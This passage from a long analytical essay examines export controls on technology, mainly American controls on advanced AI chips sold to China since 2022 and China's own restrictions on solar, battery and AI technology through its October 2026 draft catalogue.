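Those who wanted tighter limits were right that the Soviet Union learned more from scientific exchange than the United States did. Deutch and colleagues agreed that the flow was unbalanced, as expected when one side's science is better, although exchanges between senior scientists were closer to even. Defense Department studies, which the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported in January 1987, estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that export controls denied it, and that the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence to keep its advantage. That is comparable to the $9.3 billion that the controls cost the American economy in 1985, so the controls could have been worth having. But the estimates cover machines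 as well as knowledge, and do not separate out the benefit of limiting scientific exchange.

The Corson panel argued that how quickly a country used information mattered more than the balance of information. This was convincing for the Soviet Union, whose weapons designers were conservative and whose researchers worked in secretive, separate compartments, but much less so for Japan. In 1987 Senator Dave Durenberger cited an estimate that Japan took three and a half years to bring research to market and the United States seven and a half. He gave the transistor, which the panel had used in 1982 to show the benefits of openness, as an example of an American invention that others had exploited.

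If Durenberger's figures were right, Japanese firms would reach the market first unless secrecy kept an American discovery from them for about four years. This was hopeless for superconductors, since the first discovery came from Zurich and laboratories in Beijing, Grenoble, Karlsruhe and Tokyo were already working on the new materials. The materials were also so easy to make in small quantities that one American chemist joked about mixing the ingredients in a food processor and baking them in a microwave oven.

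The United States also got more back from Japan than from the Soviet Union. Japanese physicists had helped confirm the discovery that the conference was about, and American researchers, some from Defense Department institutions, toured Japanese superconductor laboratories that September. An ally with strong science is more likely both to profit from what it learns and to offer something useful in return. The closed conference in Washington did not shorten the seven and a half years.

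## American controls on advanced chips since 2022

For decades American officials tried to keep rival countries a couple of generations behind in computing, using a "sliding scale" that raised the limit on what rivals could buy as American products improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that policy in a speech, saying the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them.

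Sullivan expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to matter most over the next decade, and he called leadership in each a national security imperative. His reasons were partly economic. He said computing was a source of scientific discovery and growth as well as military modernisation. He argued for clean energy on the grounds of climate, jobs and energy independence, and did not mention weapons. He also saw controls as a way to hurt adversaries, as well as to keep dangerous goods from them. He said sanctions that year had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

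### The military reasons and the wider ones

The Commerce Department gave narrower reasons for its rule of 7 October 2022. It wrote that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. In April 2023, Sullivan also said export controls would stay focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. The military concern was genuine, since supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. The Chinese government also encourages civilian firms to share technology with the army, so an exporter can't easily tell where a chip will end up.

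The controls cover far more than the Chinese army's suppliers. An online shop in Shanghai needs a licence for the same chips as a weapons laboratory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes the long-term aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, civilian as well as military, because those models affect the economic and military struggle between the United States and China.

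Officials have also stated a relative aim in writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set conditions for selling some chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It wanted to ensure that the buyer's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". No particular weapon needs that much computing power. The bureau was comparing China's total capability with America's, as a government does when it cares about relative gains.

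The law allows for both motives. Like its predecessors since 1969, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 targets exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. But in the same act, Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. Judging by his speech, Sullivan would have wanted much the same controls if China had a small army but the world's best AI industry. The chip controls therefore rest largely on power grounds, and the military justification, though real, covers only part of what they restrict.

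### Biotechnology and clean energy

The United States did not impose nearly as extensive export controls on biotechnology and clean energy, the other two technologies in Sullivan's speech. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for a few kinds of biology equipment, such as advanced flow cytometers, which measure and sort cells. It again cited military dangers, including enhanced soldiers and biological weapons. Biden's August 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese technology firms covered chips, quantum computing and AI, but not biotechnology or clean energy.

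The United States relied on subsidies and tariffs in clean energy, where it had little to withhold because Chinese firms already led in solar panels and batteries. In 2024 Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% and on solar cells to 50%, and in 2025 Congress cut back many of the subsidies that Sullivan had praised in his speech. China had a lead to protect and restricted exports of battery know-how. Sullivan's doctrine led to broad export bans only in chips, where the United States and its allies controlled things that China could not make.

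### Thresholds and chokepoints

The chip rules depend mainly on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, scored 4,992 and just met the speed threshold. Nvidia slowed the chip's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800.

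Officials did not raise the limit of 4,800 as American chips improved. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, scores about 15,800, and its later B300 scores about 54,000, more than eleven times the limit. Officials thus let the gap between the best American chips and the permitted ones grow every year, as Sullivan had wanted. By 2026 Huawei's Ascend 950, which scores about 8,000, also exceeded the limit, so the United States was restricting chips weaker than China's best. Under the 1979 Export Administration Act, an exporter could have challenged the restriction on grounds of foreign availability, but the challenge might well have failed because Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips.

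TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a limit on exports from American soil would have achieved little by itself. The government therefore relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment. The government used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and in October 2022 it extended the rule to advanced chips for China. When President Reagan claimed a similar power over European turbine makers in 1982, their governments told them to disobey. TSMC complied, and could hardly have kept its factories running without American tools.

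China also depends on foreign suppliers for several steps in making a chip. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, supply most of the software that engineers use to design advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some older machines. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with the older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower, more expensive and more prone to error.

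AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. The 2022 rule also restricted people, requiring American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Britain had given up this kind of restriction in 1824.

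### Rule changes from 2023 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first rule a year later. It stopped sales of the A800 by dropping the test of connection speed, and it added a test of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored low enough to pass but had fast memory, so it ran trained AI models well. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chip-making equipment to the controls and restricted exports to 140 more companies.

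Each of these rules mainly concerned China and a few other countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped how many most countries could buy. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that by restricting the whole world first and then granting exemptions, the bureau gained leverage over data centre companies, which would have to report where their chips were and limit Chinese equipment in their supply chains. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes one aim as preventing China from ever reaching "escape velocity" in AI.

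Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and friendly governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The new administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This was the dependence argument, the opposite of Sullivan's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Lutnick also gave a more immediate reason: China had stopped supplying rare earth minerals and magnets, and the United States had to resume chip sales to get them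 back.

The government also bargained with other controls. It stopped sales of chip design software to China in May 2025 and lifted the ban in July under the same truce. In November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), it began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. These trades would be hard to defend for an official who thought the controls were vital to the military balance. They make more sense if the controls are partly a source of leverage, or if the American economy needs Chinese magnets more urgently than a longer lead in chips.

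On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and whose memory delivered less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls well below those limits and AMD's competing MI325X just below them, and the rule names both as examples. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their own orders. They could send China no more than half as many of each product as they had shipped to customers in the United States. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the United States.

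Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It let the first chips in under its own import licences in August, but required companies to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive did not explain why the company had stopped.

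### Foreign data centres and remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operated. But the same company could usually rent time on chips that someone else owned in Malaysia. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to bring such remote access under export controls. The House passed it, but the administration acted before the Senate did.

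The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, or to their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means a total score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Operators must add together the scores of data centres that work as a single network, and the rule also applies if an operator changes its customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face future restrictions.

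Commerce also began to require licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered likely smuggling routes, but it exempted many American companies operating there. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The Commerce Department says in the rule that it wants to undermine the ability of companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The threshold fits that purpose because developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while a bank or a hospital can do a lot with 700. The rule thus separates customers by scale, regardless of whether their work is military.

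The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

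### China's computing capacity and chip output

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, after a decline over time, but leaves out smuggled chips. Smuggling may have added about three percentage points, which would bring the two estimates close together. A large new data centre that Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest in the United States.

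Neither figure includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody seems to know how much that is. The online essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives rough bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same processing power). Epoch estimates that China itself had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the lower bound is right, Chinese companies can use at least a third more computing power than there is in China, which makes the November rule very important.

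Huawei is China's main source of new AI chips, and Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Processing power of 2026 output, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, latest chips | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the processing speed of an H100, which puts it around four years behind Nvidia. The 2026 figures are estimates of theoretical performance. In practice, Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger because its software is less mature, although it partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system.

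Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch expects half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use slower, ordinary memory, and another third to depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Only about 240,000 would use HBM made in China, and even that could be optimistic. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

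The ban on lithography machines will matter for longer. Epoch does not expect China to produce its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030. Until then, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, will struggle to pack transistors much more densely, while TSMC moves ahead. Huawei is trying to compensate by putting more silicon into each chip and, from 2030, by stacking layers of processors, which Nvidia plans to start doing in 2028.

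### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total and three times the processing power of all the H20s it had bought legally before the April 2025 ban. The paper uses two methods. The first counts chips that prosecutors or journalists had reported diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each seemed to sell.

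Both calculations depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. The total would be very different if the true share were 10% or 80%. Known cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though many are unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but their explicit allegation that chips had reached China covered only $510 million worth. Trade records add some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

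Smuggling makes chips more expensive. In two of the cases Epoch lists, buyers in China paid about 28% and 100% more than the original price, compared with the 25% that smugglers charged for British textile machinery in the 1840s. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, which reduces the dealers' risk.

Military users do not need many chips. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A control that lets through a third of a country's computing power can still hold back its AI industry, because a developer that wants 50,000 chips cannot easily get them from dealers who sell a few hundred at a time, but it will not stop a weapons laboratory that needs 50. In practice,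 the controls serve the economic purpose better than the military purpose the Commerce Department gave in 2022.

### What American companies lost

China had bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the American government stopped sales in April 2025. Nvidia then wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. Its forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales.

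It is less clear than it was in 2022 how much the United States is responsible for Nvidia's losses in China. American rules account for the losses in the spring of 2025 and for the continuing ban on Nvidia's newest chips. But Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed it again, and also held up the H200. Beijing might have been less determined to avoid American chips without the earlier controls, but that is a guess. The damage also went well beyond Nvidia. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that export controls on Chinese customers had cost the affected American suppliers $130 billion in market value. They found that these suppliers also lost business with Chinese customers the controls did not cover. Their study included restrictions from before 2022, so it does not give the cost of the chip rules alone.

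Nvidia lost sales to China while demand for its chips was booming. TSMC could make only a limited number of them, and customers elsewhere were waiting, so some of the chips that would have gone to China went to other buyers. The makers of chip-making equipment had fewer alternative customers.

### How far Chinese models trail

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but its models lag American ones by much less. Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and found that every leading model since 2023 was American, with Chinese models trailing by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's annual AI Index. The two findings are compatible because a small difference in scores can represent months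 of work.

Chinese developers were also near the frontier in 2026. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and came third on an independent index, according to the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Epoch AI reports that open-weight models worldwide have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

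A company can be only months behind the leader despite a large shortage of chips, because it can learn from other developers' papers and products and avoid many of the leader's failed experiments. Some Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, and American developers accuse some of training on the answers of American models. But the shortage still causes problems. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that Western chips were still handling most of DeepSeek's traffic.

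Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This gap is far wider than the one in test scores. It is also closer to what controls justified by the balance of power are meant to affect, because a country gains power from using AI throughout its economy rather than from test scores. But Chinese firms also charge less and give many of their models away, so the chip shortage could explain much of the revenue gap or very little of it.

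### Time bought or self-reliance

Supporters of the controls say they gained the United States several years. Their best evidence is Huawei. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei launched an AI chip that was faster on paper than Nvidia's leading product. Huawei has since lost access to TSMC and to the best memory, and it is now about four years behind. Nvidia's progress and Huawei's immature software explain some of that gap, but SMIC could not have matched TSMC's transistor density for Huawei without the machines that the controls withhold. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot catch up and that the controls should stay.

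Opponents of the controls say they created a Chinese chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Huawei expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Nvidia retreating as Chinese chipmakers take over its customers. Customers who used to prefer Nvidia now have to put up with Huawei's chips, report the faults and write software for them, which helps Huawei improve. Britain's refusal to sell its machines protected Belgian and German machine makers from competition in the same way.

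The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei already has more orders than it can fill because the controls on chip-making equipment limit how many chips it can make. The institute adds that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese companies whatever the United States did. Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s bore this out.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on chipmaking tools makes it harder to serve them. Selling H200s while withholding lithography machines is close to what the Bucy report recommended in 1976, and the reverse of Britain's machinery ban. It gives China more computing power now in exchange for a weaker chip industry later, but only if China agrees to buy the chips.

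Over the longer term, the tool ban may encourage Chinese toolmakers, just as the chip ban encouraged Huawei. But the Chinese government had been spending heavily on chips since 2014, so the controls did not necessarily cause any growth after 2022. Researchers could learn more by comparing types of tools. If the controls speed up self-reliance, Chinese toolmakers should have gained customers fastest in the types that China can no longer import, after allowing for how hard each is to build.

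Memory chips offer a similar rough comparison. Chinese companies can buy ordinary memory chips from abroad, yet China's two main memory makers had a record year in 2026. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, and the two companies still could not produce it in volume. This counts against the idea that an industry needs an embargo to develop. But high-bandwidth memory is also much harder to make, and two years is a short time to build up production.

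If Chinese companies had been free to buy the H200, the effect on Huawei's orders could have provided the most direct test of how much of its market Huawei owed to American restrictions. Beijing prevented that test by limiting imports, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. It may always have intended to replace American chips, or four years of changing American rules may have convinced it that it could not rely on them. Its internal discussions before and after October 2022 would help show which explanation is right.

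## China's controls on solar, battery and AI technology since 2020

The United States and its allies lead in chips and withhold technology from China, but China leads in solar panels and batteries. In 2021 it made about 97% of the world's solar wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become solar cells. It also makes almost all the lithium iron phosphate used in cheaper electric-car batteries. Since 2020 the Chinese government has restricted exports of the know-how behind several of these industries, while leaving most of the finished products free to sell.

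Solar panels and car batteries have little military use, so these controls are the nearest modern equivalent to Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines. China has nevertheless justified most of them on national security grounds.

### The catalogue and the dual-use list

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issue a catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export those on a much longer restricted list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in a note on its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), that the catalogue doesn't explain how officials review licence applications.

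A 2001 regulation on technology trade sets out the procedure. An exporter must obtain a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then apply for the licence itself after signing a contract. The regulation defines exports broadly, to include selling or licensing a patent, contributing know-how to a foreign joint venture and sharing it in a technical cooperation project.

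China's dual-use list is separate from its technology catalogue and covers goods as well as technology. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020, as set out in the Ministry of Commerce and General Administration of Customs' *2026 licensing catalogue for dual-use items and technologies* (2025). Officials applying the list consider who will use an item and whether it could contribute to weapons. The technology catalogue is based on foreign trade law and can include technologies with no military use. When the two ministries revised the technology catalogue in 2025, their announcement (2025) made any listed technology that was dual-use subject to export control as well.

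For a long time, China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies had little to do with great-power rivalry. It protected traditional crafts such as the making of xuan paper, which calligraphers use, and Chinese ministries removed its entries on traditional architecture only in 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The 2025 revision was the fourth since the catalogue first appeared, according to *Revision of the Catalogue of Prohibited and Restricted Export Technologies* (2025) by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. Revisions used to be rare, with twelve years between those of 2008 and 2020, but the next two came within five years.

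### Additions from 2020 to 2025

On 28 August 2020 the ministries restricted exports of technology that uses people's data to recommend content to them, with immediate effect. The rule's stated aims included economic security. It did not name a company, but the Trump administration was then trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The recommendation algorithm was the most valuable part of TikTok, and ByteDance now needed Beijing's permission to sell it. The sale did not go ahead. When American investors took control of the business in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the new company.

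At the end of December 2022 the ministries proposed to restrict methods for making solar wafers, including large wafers and light-absorbing "black silicon". The United States, India and Europe had recently begun to subsidise their own solar factories, which would have needed Chinese equipment and advice. The proposal never took effect. The ministries took comments in January 2023 and left the solar item out of the revised catalogue they published that December. They described the revision in general terms as a response to technical change.

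The same revision tightened the rules on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for electric motors and wind turbines. China had already banned exports of the technology for separating rare earths from ore. From 21 December 2023 it also banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth metals and the main kinds of rare-earth magnet. The catalogue's stated aims include national security and the public interest. The military argument has some force here because guided weapons and fighter aircraft contain these magnets, although cars and household appliances use far more of them.

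The ministries next proposed, in January 2025, to restrict technology for making advanced battery cathode materials and methods for extracting lithium and gallium. They adopted the rule on 15 July 2025, with immediate effect. Zhong (2025) reported in *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published* that a ministry spokesperson said cathode technology was increasingly used in sensitive sectors. In its note, CSET interprets the change as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

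Researchers at the University of Texas identified lithium iron phosphate's potential as a battery material in the 1990s, and the basic chemistry is public. Chinese companies lead because they have spent years learning to make the material cheaply, consistently and at large scale. The July 2025 rule therefore covers only material above certain levels of density and storage capacity, levels that foreign producers find hard to reach.

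### The controls of October 2025 and the truce

China used its dual-use powers much more aggressively than it used the catalogue. On 9 October 2025 it announced six sets of controls on rare earths, lithium batteries, superhard materials and related equipment (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025). Some applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls this the first time China had used its export controls extraterritorially. The United States had long applied its own controls to foreign chip factories.

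The Ministry of Commerce's *Decision to Impose Export Controls on Rare-Earth-Related Technologies* (2025) restricted the export of know-how. It required a licence to export drawings, process settings or simulation data for mining, refining and magnet-making, and for assembling, adjusting, maintaining, repairing or upgrading a production line. Even an uncontrolled product or service needed a licence if the exporter knew that it would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. The rule defined exporters to include Chinese citizens, so a Chinese engineer repairing a magnet factory's furnace in Vietnam could be exporting technology. Britain had earlier tried to stop its mechanics from leaving, largely because they too could take know-how abroad.

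A ministry spokesman linked these controls partly to an American rule of 29 September that extended restrictions to affiliates of companies already subject to them. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the two governments suspended the controls and the American rule for a year.

China also partly eased an older control. Its December 2024 order on exports to the United States banned sales of dual-use items to American military users and blocked sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in general. In Announcement No. 72, the Ministry of Commerce (2025) suspended the second restriction until 27 November 2026 but left the military ban in force.

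Neither suspension applied to the technology catalogue, so the 2023 ban on exporting magnet-making technology and the July 2025 restrictions on battery materials stayed in force throughout the truce.

### The announcement of 16 October 2026

The latest proposal, *Announcement No. 48* (2026), is the largest of the decade. The two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

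The solar additions cover technology for making polysilicon (the raw material), wafers and cells, including the wafer technology dropped in 2023. The ministries would ban exports of production technology for perovskite and tandem cells, newer designs that can turn more sunlight into electricity. The controls would also cover the key equipment that embodies a listed technology. In accompanying answers to reporters, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that solar technology usually leaves the country when a company exports, installs, adjusts or upgrades a production line, and that companies doing so would need a licence.

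The AI entries are more complicated. *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, goes through the thresholds in the annex. Some of these thresholds depend on categories in China's data security law, where "core data" is the most sensitive and "important data" the next most sensitive.

| | Exports prohibited | Exports restricted |
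|---|---|---|
| AI models | Trained on China's core data | Trained on important data, or meeting any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| AI agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Several alternative tests, such as splitting a task into at least 20 steps, or coordinating at least 60 agents, with set levels of accuracy |
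| Chips | – | Design technology for advanced processors and memory, for example those made at 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | – | Technology for running clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |

According to Rong, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but meets the ranking test. One of the agent tests restricts systems that make fast decisions, control many units at once and beat 90% of human players in standard games. Tencent and NetEase have built such systems for video games. They could still sell the games abroad but might need a licence to transfer the decision-making technology.

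A foreign customer could keep using any of these models through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The ministry does not count this as exporting the model because the technology stays with the developer, but it would count installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence.

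One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring anyone who exports a listed technology to register first with the Ministry of Commerce until the final catalogue comes into force. The duty applies to transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, and deals in which a foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or controller. It also covers deals already under way. Exporters must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

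Registration is a weaker control than licensing, although reports have confused the two. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, named two companies that had registered. The news site ChinaTechNews.com, in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), translated the post as saying that they had "obtained" open-source and overseas licensing rights. The original Chinese post, *What is "China's AI ban" about?* (2026), says that they had completed registration and then released or licensed their technology. It mentions no approval, and the announcement sets out no procedure for refusing one.

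Comments closed on 15 November. In early December the 40 additions were still a proposal, so the registration duty remained in force. The final list could take much longer, since the ministries took nearly a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and more than six months to finish the one they proposed in January 2025. They may also drop some of the proposed items, as they did with solar wafers in 2023.

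### The exemption for open technology

The draft does not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. This exempts many of the best Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights DeepSeek has published, and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt.

New open-source releases would fall under the controls but qualify for automatic licences, as Caixin reported in *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar* (2026). The ministry describes the process as close to "file and export" and also offers it for building and running data centres abroad, having chips made in foreign factories, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards.

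The American AI Diffusion Rule, since repealed, similarly controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not those of open-weight models. If the Chinese draft takes effect unchanged, a foreign company will be able to download a leading Chinese open-weight model freely, but a Chinese developer will need a licence to install a less capable closed model on that company's servers if the model meets one of the tests.

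### Protecting an industrial lead

The thresholds are the best evidence that China wants to protect its industrial lead. One of the restricted items is polysilicon technology for production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year. At roughly two grams of silicon per watt, a single line of that size can supply about 15 gigawatts of panels annually, which is more than any army needs. The ministry justified the solar additions by pointing to the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft, defence, unmanned equipment and secure infrastructure, but a threshold based on military use would concern a cell's weight, efficiency or resistance to radiation, rather than the ability to compete in the mass market.

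The test for models is similar, since a place in the world's top ten depends on how a model compares with its rivals, not on what it can do in absolute terms. As foreign models improve, an older Chinese model could fall out of the top ten and, if it met none of the other tests, become free to export. The ministry has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model that could help an attacker last year can still do so after ten better ones appear, though a government worried about misuse might reasonably use rank as a rough measure of danger.

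The biomedical rules are even harder to explain on security grounds. The ministries would ban transfers of ownership of certain platforms for making cell and gene therapies, but would still let companies license them to foreigners. A licensee can learn as much about making the therapy as a buyer can, so the two arrangements differ in who owns the technology and collects the income from it. In the TikTok deal of January 2026, ByteDance likewise licensed its algorithm rather than selling it. The security case is stronger for the proposed ban on exporting certain technologies involving pathogens, which the ministry tied to biosecurity.

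Chinese commentators are fairly open about the industrial motive. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, analysts said China had gone from depending on foreign technology to both importing and exporting it, and now had to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Rong says the new list settles which technologies count as core national assets.

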